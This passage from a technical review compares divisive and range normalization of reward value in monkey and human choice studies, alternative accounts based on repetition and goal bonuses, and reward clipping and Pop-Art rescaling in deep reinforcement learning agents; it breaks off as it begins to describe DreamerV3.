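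Zimmermann and colleagues explain this with a simulated circuit. Each option has a unit that receives the option's value as input. An inhibitory unit adds up the activity of all these units and divides each one's input by 1 plus that sum. If every connection has a strength of 1, a lone option worth 20 settles at an activity of 4, because 20/(1 + 4) = 4. When a second option worth 20 appears, each settles at about 2.9. A slower copy of this circuit, which reflects rewards from roughly the past minute, also inhibits the fast one. The best time constants were 75 seconds for one monkey and 60 for the other, or about 24 to 30 trials.

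The circuit adapts to the spread of rewards without storing a minimum or a maximum, so behaviour that looks like range adaptation need not come from a range calculation. The effect varied from day to day, and the circuit predicted some of that variation, with correlations of 0.45 in one monkey and 0.31 in the other (about 21% and 10% of the variance). Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare their circuit with a range rule, which also predicts more consistent choices when rewards vary less. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that division can produce the effect than that division produced it in these monkeys.

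### Division inside the learning rule

Louie's 2022 model applies division during learning instead of during choice. It passes each reward through the curve U(R) = Rⁿ/(σⁿ + Rⁿ) before calculating the reward prediction error. The denominator contains only the constant σ and the reward itself, so other options have no direct effect. Context can still affect the result if σ depends on past rewards.

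When n is greater than 1, the curve gets steeper at first and then flattens. For n = 2, it is steepest at about 0.58σ. As a result, equal surprises in opposite directions produce unequal prediction errors. For example, a learner with n = 2 might expect 20 and receive either 10 or 30. If σ is 60, the better outcome produces an error of +0.10 and the worse one an error of −0.07. If σ is 20, the errors are +0.19 and −0.30. The learner with σ = 60 therefore prefers gambles because it gives more weight to good surprises, while the learner with σ = 20 avoids gambles because it gives more weight to bad ones.

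Psychologists usually explain such differences by giving a learner separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Louie simulated 50 learners that each had a single learning rate but differed in σ. Learners with lower σ were more risk-averse (correlation −0.89). When he fitted the usual model to their choices, the fit was good but wrongly implied that two learning rates caused their preferences. It may therefore be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal learns differently from good and bad surprises or compresses the rewards themselves.

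The same asymmetry could let a population of neurons learn the whole distribution of rewards, an idea called distributional reinforcement learning. Each learner settles on an estimate at which its positive and negative errors balance. The more heavily it weights good surprises relative to bad ones, the higher that estimate is. Louie simulated 40 learners with different values of σ and recovered the approximate shape of the reward distribution from their estimates and asymmetries, even when the distribution had several peaks. Recorded dopamine neurons show a similar relationship between asymmetry and the reward at which their response switches from negative to positive.

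Louie notes that σ is usually a property of a whole network, so it might not differ between neighbouring neurons. But differences between neurons in the strength of their reward input would have the same effect, since doubling the input is equivalent to halving σ. This makes the mechanism plausible, though the evidence for it is that simulations resemble recordings. Schütt and colleagues' efficient code also accounts for the diversity of dopamine responses, without dividing by a total.

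### Adding a third option

Bavard and Palminteri tested the rules on human learning in eight experiments with 500 participants. In the main experiments, participants saw symbols in fixed groups of two or three, corresponding to the four contexts in the table. They saw each group 45 times, and in most versions they saw the reward from every option in the group. Participants then chose between all possible pairs of symbols, including pairs from different groups, without feedback. They also rated each symbol's value.

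People chose the best option from a group of three slightly more often than the best option from a group of two. If they had learned values by dividing by the total, they should have liked the option from the group of three less. They also chose the 50-point option from the wide group of three less often than the 50-point option that was best in a narrow group, so they had not simply learned the number of points. Both rules predict this second result, so only the first distinguishes between them. The ratings also depended on a symbol's position within its group, not on how many symbols the group contained. In three of the experiments, the narrow groups were at the top of the scale, with averages from 50 to 86, and the results led to the same conclusion.

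But the range rule also failed to predict several results. It gives the best option in every group a value of 1, yet people chose the best options from wide groups more often than those from narrow groups. For the same reason, it wrongly predicts no difference between the best options from groups of two and groups of three. Its largest error was to value middle options at 0.5, when people treated them as only a little better than the worst ones. Bavard and Palminteri therefore raised the range-normalized value to a power, which averaged 2.97 across participants and lowers the value of a middle option to about 0.13. The same adjustment did not significantly improve the divisive model.

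The models' predictions were not very accurate in absolute terms. Bavard and Palminteri fitted each model to the learning phase, then scored its predictions for the 180 test choices by log-likelihood. Scores closer to zero are better, and chance would score −125. In the first three experiments, the nonlinear range model averaged −98, the plain range model −117, the divisive model −143, and a model that learned the actual points −275. The scores clearly favour the range rules, but the divisive model predicted worse than chance. One likely reason is that people chose well in the learning phase, so a model fitted to that phase would predict the test choices with too much certainty.

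Two further experiments suggest that the nonlinearity isn't a fixed property of how people see rewards. For some groups, the researchers made the best option unavailable on half or three quarters of the trials, so participants often had to choose the middle one. Its learned value then rose to somewhere between those of the worst and best options. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that people pay more attention to rewards they have chosen.

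Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*: people tend to repeat choices they have made often. Their model learns the actual rewards and adds a bias that grows each time someone picks an option. They tested it on nine new datasets and six published ones, including the two experiments with unavailable options. It fitted the data better than the divisive model and both range models in every comparison they made.

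In one of their new tasks, two options each averaged 70 points. One came from a group whose other options averaged 40 and 10, and the other came from a group with smaller differences. The range rule gives both a value of 1, but 74% of participants preferred the option from the wider group when first given the choice. Simple division predicts this preference because the wider group has a smaller total. The repetition model also predicts it, because people chose the best option more often in the wider group, where it was easier to identify.

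A separate task with two options that each paid out 70% of the time gives more direct evidence that repetition affects choice. Participants saw the group with the smaller difference 50 times and the other group 30 times. This reversed the usual preference, and 71% chose the option from the group they had seen more often. Repetition may therefore explain some choices that researchers had attributed to normalization, but it cannot explain why the slope of a neuron's response changes with the rewards on offer.

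### Learning a value or comparing options

In the peer reviews published with Bavard and Palminteri's paper, one reviewer's main objection to its conclusion was that earlier researchers had mostly proposed that division happens during choice. The reviewer also pointed out that the final test offered only two symbols at a time, whereas division makes its distinctive predictions when people choose among three or more. People could learn values by the range rule and still divide them by the total when they compare options. The ratings don't settle this, because they too measure what people learned.

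The reviewer also cites two studies in which the experimenters described the options, so participants did not have to learn their values. Both studies added alternatives to the choice set, and both supported division over the range rule. Bavard and Palminteri replied that values in their task form when people see the outcomes, so the later test can show which rule shaped them. They accept that division may describe other kinds of decision.

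The reviewer also objects that an efficient code should adapt to the whole distribution of rewards, and that tracking the minimum and maximum seems needlessly complicated. The first objection is weaker for the orbitofrontal cortex, where Rustichini and colleagues found nearly linear responses that did not follow the distribution of offers.

Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025), in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, separated learning from choice. In two experiments with 98 participants in total, people learned the values of three coloured coins, rated them, and then chose among either two or all three. The best coin was worth 50 or 55 points, the second was worth 5 less, and the third was worth either 18 or 40. Raising the value of the third coin increases the total but narrows the range, so the two rules predict opposite effects on the gap between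 the other coins. For coins worth 50 and 45, dividing by the total shrinks the gap from 0.044 to 0.037, while dividing by the range widens it from 0.16 to 0.5.

Neither rule matched the results. When the third coin was worth more, people gave both of the better coins lower ratings, as dividing by the total predicts. But the gap between those ratings shrank only slightly on average and widened for many participants. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos tested a version of the range rule that does not subtract the minimum and therefore wrongly predicts higher ratings for both coins. Subtracting the minimum would not make the rule fit, because the best coin would then always have a value of 1.

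Their preferred model instead values each option by how often it wins in remembered comparisons with the others. A better third coin wins more of these comparisons, which lowers the count for the other two. The gap between those two can grow or shrink depending on which pairs a person compares most often. This model best fit 53% of participants in the first experiment and 65% in the second.

Showing the third coin at the moment of choice did not detectably change how people chose between the better two. This is evidence against division at the choice stage, at least for a few well-learned values. The task closely followed an earlier one by Louie and colleagues, in which two monkeys chose less accurately when the third option was more valuable. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos suggest that those monkeys may still have been learning. If the monkeys picked a good third option more often, they would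 have had less feedback about the other two.

### Which rule fits which part of the brain

Bavard and Palminteri suggest that the range rule suits the orbitofrontal cortex and dopamine neurons, and that division by the total may suit areas involved in perception and attention, such as the parietal cortex. Kobayashi and colleagues' recordings from the central and lateral orbitofrontal cortex provide a fairly direct argument against simple division there. Their narrow and wide sets of juice volumes both add up to 1.02 ml, so simple division would leave a neuron's slope unchanged, but some responses were steeper for the narrow set. The argument is weaker if the division rule squares each volume first, because the squared volumes have different totals. Zimmermann and colleagues add that orbitofrontal neurons signal value independently of the other options in the current choice, which is hard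 to reconcile with division across those options.

The medial orbitofrontal cortex is the main exception, because the divisive equation outperformed the range rule there. Yamada and colleagues point out that neurons in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex adapt even when an animal has no choice, whereas the relative signals they recorded were strongest during free choice. The brain may first adapt values to the recent range and then divide them when options compete.

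The evidence from dopamine neurons distinguishes less well between the two rules. In Tobler and colleagues' main experiment, each picture predicted either some juice or nothing. Dividing the juice by the total therefore gives 1 for every volume, as does dividing by the range, so both rules fit the neurons' nearly identical responses.

Human brain scans have not settled the question either. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025) scanned 14 people on three days while they considered single products and bundles of two. Activity in three frontal areas, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex, changed less per dollar of value for bundles than for single products. The two kinds of trial came in random order, so the scale must have changed immediately. Both rules predict the smaller response, because a bundle adds to the total and bundles cover a wider range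 of values. Cross and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between the two rules.

People's bids point more towards division, though only indirectly. Each extra dollar in the value of a single item added only about 73 cents to participants' bids for a bundle, and a divisive formula fitted the bids better than a straight line, a power curve or a logarithm. But people may want a second item less once they have the first, which would produce a similar pattern whatever rule their neurons follow.

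Division is also hard to rule out because researchers can choose what goes into the total. *Perceptual resolution of ambiguity*, a study of vision, describes recent models in which the group of neurons that supplies the total changes with the task. If a model can leave the third option out of the total whenever that option has no effect, Bavard and Palminteri's main result no longer counts against division. For a fair test, researchers have to specify in advance which options and which past rewards belong in the total.

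## Do preferences stay the same when the value code changes?

Range adaptation creates a problem for any later brain stage that compares firing rates. If a cell fires 20 spikes per second for a drop of juice today and 10 tomorrow, the rate alone doesn't show whether the offer has shrunk or the scale has changed. Padoa-Schioppa and Rustichini (2014), in *Rational Attention and Adaptive Coding*, pointed out that adaptation should therefore make choices depend on the surrounding rewards in a way that behaviour does not show.

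Suppose a monkey chooses between 0 to 2 drops of juice A and 0 to 5 drops of juice B. The cells for each juice fire at up to 40 spikes per second and adapt fully to the range of that juice. One drop of A produces 20 spikes per second, and so do 2.5 drops of B. If the monkey always took the juice with the higher firing rate, it would treat one drop of A as equal to 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter then raised the largest offer of B to 10 drops, each drop of B would add 4 spikes per second instead of 8, and it would take 5 drops to match one drop of A. The exchange rate between the juices would double even though the monkey's taste had not changed. An experimenter could produce any exchange rate by choosing the ranges. The problem would disappear if both groups of cells adapted to one shared range, but recordings indicate that each group adapts to its own.

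### Changing the range of one juice

Rustichini and colleagues tested this prediction in 220 sessions with two monkeys. Each session had two blocks of 110 to 260 trials, and the researchers halved or doubled the range of one juice between the blocks. In each block they estimated ρ, the number of drops of B that the monkey treated as equal to one drop of A. If the monkeys compared adapted firing rates directly, ρ should have differed by a factor of 2 between the blocks. The average ratio of the two ρ values was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

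Other influences on the monkeys' choices could have hidden an effect, so the researchers controlled for the most likely ones. The relative value of two juices tends to rise over a day, presumably because the animals become less thirsty, so the researchers alternated sessions in which a range grew with sessions in which it shrank. Monkeys can also tire of a juice, and they tend to repeat their last choice. The researchers therefore made sure that the monkey chose and drank the two juices in the same proportions in both blocks, adding trials with only one juice on offer where necessary.

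The predicted factor of 2 assumes that the cells adapted fully. The neural recordings in the paper came from a different experiment, so the cells may have adapted only partially in these sessions, as Conen and Padoa-Schioppa found in theirs. If doubling the range reduced a cell's slope by a quarter instead of a half, the predicted ratio would be 1.33. The measured ratio of 1.006 is hard to reconcile even with this lower prediction, so some later stage probably corrects for the change of scale.

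### A correction in the connections

The correction that Rustichini and colleagues propose is the brain's counterpart of output preservation in an artificial network. In their model, a later stage multiplies the firing of the A cells by a connection strength K_A and the firing of the B cells by K_B, and the monkey takes the juice with the larger product. With full adaptation, an offer of q drops from a range of 0 to Q produces a firing rate of νq/Q, where ν is the maximum rate. The monkey is therefore indifferent when

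K_A × νq_A/Q_A = K_B × νq_B/Q_B

For preferences to stay the same, this has to hold whenever q_B = ρq_A, whatever the ranges. Substituting ρq_A for q_B and cancelling ν and q_A gives

K_A/K_B = ρQ_A/Q_B

In the example, ρ is 2.5. With ranges of 2 and 5 drops, the ratio is 2.5 × 2/5 = 1, so the two sets of connections should be equally strong. When B's range grows to 10, the ratio falls to 0.5. The B cells' connections must then be twice as strong as the A cells', because the B cells fire half as much as before for the same number of drops. Rustichini and colleagues call the ratio approximate because, when the ranges are unequal in value, the ratio that brings the most reward leaves a small bias towards the juice with the larger range.

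This correction doesn't undo the benefit of adaptation, because the noise arises in the cells' firing, before the connections multiply it. Making a poorly adapted cell's connections ten times stronger would amplify its noise tenfold along with its signal.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Rustichini and colleagues infer it from the monkeys' stable choices and from their theory, and they call for experiments that test whether the connections change. Padoa-Schioppa and Rustichini suggest that the brain might make the adjustment through Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together.

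If the connections change more slowly than the cells adapt, preferences should shift briefly after a change of range. In the example, the monkey would undervalue B until the connections adjusted. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that such a lag could explain anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts how much people will pay for something, although anchoring effects are smaller than uncorrected adaptation would cause. Their experiment is a weak test for such a lag, because a bias that lasted only ten or twenty trials would have little effect on an estimate from more than a hundred.

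### Loss aversion

A stable exchange rate between two juices doesn't guarantee that other preferences are stable. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that a monkey's utility function, which relates the amount of a reward to how much the monkey values it, changes with the rewards on offer. People's loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, seems to change too. In *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, Brochard and Daunizeau reanalysed two brain-scanning studies in which people accepted or rejected gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The range of gains differed between the studies, and people's loss aversion gradually adapted to the range they were offered.

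This could happen if people scale gains and losses separately, each to its own range. If gains go up to $40 and losses up to $20, each dollar of gain counts for 1/40 and each dollar of loss for 1/20. People would then accept an even chance of winning or losing only if the gain was more than twice the loss. If both went up to $20, they would accept any such gamble whose gain was larger than its loss.

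Brochard and Daunizeau propose a model that works similarly but doesn't calculate a range. Some units in a network respond to gains and others to losses, and both kinds feed into integration units whose output levels off for strong inputs. The connections from an integration unit's active inputs weaken when its output is above half its maximum and strengthen when it is below half. Large gains push the integration units towards their limit, so a wide range of gains weakens the gain connections and makes people look more averse to losses. A wide range of losses has the opposite effect.

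Networks fitted to people's choices in one study could predict choices in the other only if they included this rule. But the two studies had different participants and may have differed in other ways. Only the gains varied, so the predicted effect of changing the range of losses remains untested. In principle, the correction proposed for juices would work here too, because stronger connections from the gain units would restore the original balance. People's choices suggest that this correction is absent or incomplete for gambles.

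### Options learned in separate contexts

Clearer errors appear when people compare options they learned about separately. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) taught 60 people about symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In one pair, the better symbol won €1 on 75% of trials and the worse one on 25%. Another pair had the same probabilities but a 10-cent prize. Two more pairs involved losses of the same sizes. Participants then chose between all possible pairs of symbols without feedback.

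The better 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents per choice on average, and the worse €1 symbol was worth 25 cents. Across all their pairings, however, participants chose the 10-cent symbol 71% of the time and the €1 symbol 41%. They also preferred the 10-cent symbol when the two appeared together. Participants even chose the better symbol of the 10-cent loss pair, which lost money on average, more often than the worse symbol of the 10-cent gain pair, which made money.

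Bavard and colleagues explain this with a learner that mixes two versions of each reward:

ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × actual reward

The relative reward is 1 for a win and 0 for no win, whether the prize is €1 or 10 cents. With an ω of 0.5, about the participants' average, the better 10-cent symbol has a value of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.41, while the worse €1 symbol has a value of 0.25. Any ω above about 0.26 reverses the correct preference.

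Participants with a higher ω chose better in the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse in the final test. One would expect this trade-off, but the researchers estimated ω from the same choices, so the correlation describes the pattern more than it tests the explanation. The relative model also predicted choices better in the second half of learning than in the first. Participants who realized that the symbols came in fixed pairs tended to have a higher ω, which suggests that relative values depend partly on understanding the task.

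The errors also indicate that information about scale is lost during learning, before the choice is made. Bavard and colleagues compared five models, and the one that learned the actual amounts and rescaled them only when choosing fitted worst. That model would still have the actual amounts at the final test, so it should not prefer the 10-cent symbol.

This may also be why the monkeys did better. They kept choosing between the two juices as the ranges changed, so their brains had the experience needed to calibrate one scale against the other. People did not see symbols from different pairs together until the final test. A person who remembers only that a symbol was the better of its pair can't tell whether that pair paid in cents or euros.

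Other groups of people make the same kind of error. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) summarize a later experiment by Bavard's group with 800 people. In the key test, one symbol paid 10 points 25% of the time and the other paid 1 point 75% of the time. People chose the first only 42% of the time, although it was worth more than three times as much on average. Molinaro and Collins also analyse data from 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. When these participants chose between the best symbol from a losing pair and the worst from a winning pair, they took the more valuable one only 40% of the time. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) compared countries and concluded that the effect isn't limited to Western, educated, industrialized, rich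 and democratic ones.

### Rewards for reaching a goal

These errors could also arise without normalization if, as Molinaro and Collins suggest, people reward themselves for picking the best available option. In their model, a learner's reward is a mixture of the actual reward and a bonus, which is 1 if the option turned out best and 0 otherwise. The bonus changes the reward itself, whereas range adaptation changes the scale on which the brain represents it. In the 2018 experiment, the two ideas lead to the same formula, so its data can't distinguish between them.

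Molinaro and Collins designed an experiment to separate the range rule from the goal model. Fifty people learned about two groups of three symbols, worth 14, 50 and 86 points on average in each group. Participants saw each full group 20 times. They also saw the middle symbol of the first group 20 times with only the worst symbol, and the middle symbol of the second group 20 times with only the best. The range rule gives both middle symbols a value of 0.5. The goal model predicts a preference for the first, because it was the best available option in 20 of its 40 appearances, while the second never was.

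People chose the first middle symbol 76% of the time when the two appeared together. They rated it at 56 points on average and the other at 39. The range rule could explain this result if people treated every pair as a separate context with its own range. To discourage this, Molinaro and Collins ran a version in which the unavailable symbol and its outcome stayed on the screen, and the preference remained.

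But the experiment can't separate the effect of goals from the effect of repetition. Participants chose correctly about 90% of the time during learning, so they must have picked the first middle symbol far more often than the second. If people tend to repeat their choices, they would also prefer the first symbol for that reason.

### Repeated choices

In the repetition model of Wagner and colleagues, the learned values stay accurate, and errors come only from a bias towards options that people have chosen often. Each option has a bias between 0 and 1. Choosing an option moves its bias a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and choosing another option in the same context moves it the same fraction towards 0. People choose according to the sum of each option's value and bias.

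This model fitted the choices of 90% of the participants in the 2018 experiment better than the rival models did. Whenever participants as a group preferred a losing symbol to a winning one in the final test, they had also picked the losing symbol more often during learning. The repetition model fitted best in 12 of the 15 data sets that Wagner and colleagues analysed. The goal model fitted best in one of the other three, which came from a task with three symbols per group and feedback about all of them.

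The model's success depends partly on the units of reward. The bias can never exceed 1, but it can easily outweigh a difference of 17.5 cents, which is only 0.175 when rewards are in euros. In the experiment with 800 people, the two symbols in the key test differed by 1.75 points on average, too much for the bias to outweigh. Bavard's group had added a form of repetition to a model of those data and found that repetition alone was not enough. Wagner and colleagues suggest that this difference in scale may be part of the reason, but they did not reanalyse that experiment. If all the points were divided by 10, the bias could outweigh the difference, but the strength of repetition relative to reward would then depend on the modeller's choice of units.

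Independent evidence supports both ideas. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* found that people came to prefer initially neutral images that had served as goals. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* found that repeating actions made people rely less on planning towards a goal. The brain may well do both, and Wagner and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out goals or normalization.

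### Telling the explanations apart

The effects of goals and repetition are difficult to separate in people who learn well. The repetition bias for an option tends towards the share of trials on which a person picks it, while the average bonus for reaching the goal is the share of trials on which that option turns out best. These two shares are almost the same for someone who nearly always picks the best option.

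They differ when people make mistakes, and Wagner and colleagues induced such mistakes. Participants learned about one pair of symbols that paid out 60% and 40% of the time, and another that paid out 76% and 56% of the time. In one version, misleading early results made the 76% symbol harder to identify, so participants picked the best symbol in each pair about equally often during learning. When those two symbols then appeared together, exactly half of the participants chose each. In a version without the misleading start, 83% of participants chose the 76% symbol. These results fit repetition well, but each version had only about 30 participants, and the misleading results may also have lowered the value people learned for the 76% symbol.

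Their experiment with unequal numbers of trials also supports repetition as an explanation, but the extra trials gave people both more chances to choose the preferred symbol and more information about it. Participants were generally more certain about the value of symbols they had chosen often. They also rated these symbols higher than others of equal value, so repetition may affect people's beliefs about an option as well as their choices.

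The coin experiment by Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos, however, suggests that context has some effect on remembered value. During learning, each coin appeared alone three times, and participants clicked on it to collect its reward. They therefore had equal practice with every coin and did not choose between coins. Even so, when the third coin was worth more, they gave the two better coins lower ratings before making any choices. Neither repetition nor a bonus for picking the best available option predicts this.

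To separate the effects of goals from those of repetition, researchers could make people pick the worse of two symbols on some trials and show them both outcomes. Repeating the choice should make the worse symbol more attractive, while repeatedly missing the better outcome should make it less attractive. However, forced choices may not create the same bias as free ones. Wagner and colleagues reanalysed the experiments in which Bavard and Palminteri sometimes made the best option unavailable, and their model fitted better if the trials without that option did not add to the bias.

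To test for normalization, researchers could use one group of symbols worth 0, 80 and 100 points and another worth 60, 80 and 100. Good learners would rarely pick either 80-point symbol, because neither is the best in its group. The goal and repetition models therefore predict almost no preference between the two. The range rule predicts a clear preference for the one from the first group, because it values that symbol at 0.8 and the other at 0.5.

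## What do clipping and rescaling do to an agent that learns values?

An artificial network can store a value of 1,000 as easily as a value of 1, so it has no close equivalent of a neuron's limited firing rate. The size of its rewards matters mainly while it learns. Deep networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the error. The adjustment is proportional to the error in the last layer, and in earlier layers it is also proportional to the last layer's weights, because earlier layers affect the output through those weights. Doubling the rewards, and so the values the network has to predict, eventually doubles both the errors and the last layer's weights, which quadruples the updates to earlier layers.

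A designer can compensate with a lower learning rate only if they know the size of the rewards in advance. But an agent may find much larger rewards as it improves, and designers often want to use the same settings for many tasks. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games with the original rewards, the typical size of the gradients varied by more than six orders of magnitude between games, so any single learning rate was far too high for some games or far too low for others.

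### Clipping Atari rewards

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published DQN, a deep network that learned to play a variety of Atari games. To use the same settings for every game, they clipped both rewards and prediction errors to between −1 and 1. Clipping the rewards is harmless in Pong, where they never fall outside that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, and van Hasselt and colleagues give the value of a pellet as 25. Clipping turns both rewards into 1, so an agent trained this way prefers three pellets to one ghost and has no reason to take a risk for the ghost.

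Clipping therefore makes an agent respond more to how often rewards come than to how large they are. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can make learning easier and works well when the number of rewards is a good proxy for the score. That is often true in Atari games. In other tasks, the agent may learn a policy that suits the clipped rewards but is clearly worse for the real ones, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns.

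Clipping also only partly solves the original problem. It narrowed the spread of gradient sizes across the Atari games, but only to just under four orders of magnitude, partly because games differ in how often they give rewards as well as in how large the rewards are. And it doesn't enlarge small rewards, since a reward of 0.001 is already inside the interval.

### One Pop-Art update

Pop-Art, the alternative from van Hasselt and colleagues, leaves the rewards alone and normalizes the targets that the network learns to predict. The network's estimate for a situation is

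estimate = σ(Wh + b) + μ

Here h is the output of the earlier layers, W and b are the weight and bias of the last layer, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. The part in brackets is the stored value, and the rest converts it back into points. When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm first updates its statistics:

μ_new = (1 − β)μ + βY

ν_new = (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ_new = √(ν_new − μ_new²)

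The number β sets how fast the statistics change, and ν is a running average of the squared targets. The algorithm then changes the last layer so that the new statistics don't alter any estimate:

W_new = (σ/σ_new)W

b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose μ is 20, σ is 10 (so ν is 500), and β is 0.2. A target of 40 raises μ to 24 and ν to 720, so σ becomes 12. The table tracks a situation where h is 1.

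| | Before | New scale, old weights | New scale, corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and b | 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Stored value | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Estimate | 36 | 43.2 | 36 |

Without the correction, the estimate would jump to 43.2, above the target, before the agent had learned anything from that target. The correction also keeps the estimate unchanged in every other situation. For h = 0, for example, the estimate is 30 before and after.

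The network learns only after this rescaling. On the new scale, the target is (40 − 24)/12 = 1.33 and the stored value is 1, so the error is 0.33. With a learning rate of 0.1, W and b each rise by 0.033, and the estimate rises to 36.8.

A network with no normalization at all would make the same change in its last layer. With a weight of 6, a bias of 30 and an error of 4, it would raise the weight and bias by 0.4 each and also arrive at 36.8. Pop-Art differs in the earlier layers, where its updates are smaller by a factor of σ², here 144. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that, under ordinary gradient descent, Pop-Art always has exactly the same effect as keeping the original targets and dividing the earlier layers' updates by σ². The method can therefore be described as changing the internal code for value or as changing the size of the learning update.

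Pop-Art also limits how much a sudden huge reward can disrupt learning. It updates its normalization statistics before it updates the network, so a normalized target can never be further from zero than √((1 − β)/β). This limit is 2 when β is 0.2, even for a target of a million, and about 100 when β is 0.0001, the value used for the Atari games.

### Does output preservation matter in practice?

To test the two parts of Pop-Art separately, van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Most numbers were between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. The researchers tuned the settings for each of three methods and ran each one 50 times.

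Plain gradient descent needed a low learning rate to stay stable on the rare large numbers, so it barely improved between them. Normalization without output preservation allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each large number changed the scale and spoiled the estimates for all the small ones. This method worked best when it adjusted its scale very slowly, with β at 0.0001. Pop-Art worked best with β at about 0.3, more than 3,000 times faster, and had much lower errors than either alternative. This is good evidence that output preservation helps when the scale has to change quickly. But the task involved no rewards or actions, and the Atari experiments had no version that rescaled without preserving outputs.

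Van Hasselt and colleagues compared two versions of an improved DQN agent, one with clipped rewards and the other with Pop-Art and the original rewards. Pop-Art kept typical gradient sizes roughly between 1 and 20 for 95% of games. It did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. Its median advantage was 0.4% and its mean advantage was 34%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

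The mean is hard to rely on. By the paper's own formula, the raw scores in its appendix imply that the fall in Video Pinball alone would lower the mean by more than 300 percentage points, so those scores do not reproduce a gain of 34. The median suggests that the two methods did about equally well overall, with very large differences in individual games:

| Game | Random | Human | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
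|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored far more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, because both agents effectively planned only about a dozen seconds ahead. The clipped agent's cruder goal happened to suit the game better than the Pop-Art agent's short-sighted pursuit of the real points.

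Removing the clipping gives an agent the right objective, but the agent may then fail to learn it. For example, the Pop-Art agent scored lower than random play in Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command.

Results from later tests are also mixed. Hessel and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together, to move along a chain of nine states. Its performance fell rapidly when they made all the rewards much larger or smaller than 1. With Pop-Art, it did better across reward sizes spanning several orders of magnitude. The researchers also replaced several Atari-specific choices, including clipping, with adaptive methods. The resulting system remained competitive on Atari and did much better than the Atari-tuned system on 28 control tasks that neither had been tuned for. Because they changed several components together, this comparison doesn't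 isolate Pop-Art's contribution.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports a similar test on Catch, a simple game of catching falling objects, with scores from 0 for random play to 1 for ideal play. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, a standard actor-critic agent scored 0.002, and the same agent with Pop-Art scored 0.996. With rewards divided by 1,000, both scored close to 0. One possible reason is that Pop-Art normalizes value learning, while the policy may still receive a signal in the original tiny units. Many versions of Pop-Art also set a minimum for σ to avoid dividing by a number near zero, which would stop them from fully scaling up very small rewards.

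### How closely does this match the brain?

Pop-Art resembles the correction that Rustichini and colleagues proposed for monkeys choosing between juices. In their model, doubling the range of a juice halves the firing that each drop produces, and the later connections double in strength. In Pop-Art, doubling σ halves the stored value of each point, and the output stage doubles its multiplier. In both cases the two changes cancel, so a drop or a point is worth as much as before.

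But a steeper neural response reduces the effect of noise on every choice the animal makes, while Pop-Art's rescaling improves only learning. After training, a programmer could merge σ and μ into the last layer and delete the normalization without changing any estimates.

Pop-Art's correction is also faster. A program calculates it exactly and applies it to every situation at once, in the same step, whereas the brain would have to learn its correction gradually.

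A missing correction would also harm the Atari agent and the juice model differently. In the Atari agent, all actions share one μ and one σ, so changing them without a correction would move every estimate but leave the actions in the same order. In the worked example, estimates of 36 and 30 would become 43.2 and 36. The agent would choose the same action as before, and the harm would come later, as temporal difference learning spread the errors between states. In the juice model, each juice has its own scale, so an uncorrected change would immediately alter the monkey's exchange rate between juices.

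The closest artificial match is therefore an agent that scales each kind of reward separately. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses Pop-Art to normalize the returns from each type of reward separately. If such an agent added up its values for, say, speed and safety, output preservation would keep the trade-off between them fixed, much as the proposed correction does for juices.

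Pop-Art also corrects for a shift in the mean. The juice model doesn't need this correction, because in that model a cell's firing depends only on the amount of juice and the largest amount on offer. Real orbitofrontal cells also adapt partially to the smallest offer, so if the brain fully preserves its values, it probably needs to correct for that too.

### DreamerV3: compression without a changed goal

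Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, took a different approach in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises on imagined sequences of events. They wanted to avoid statistics that shift during training, so they gave the network a fixed way to compress large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

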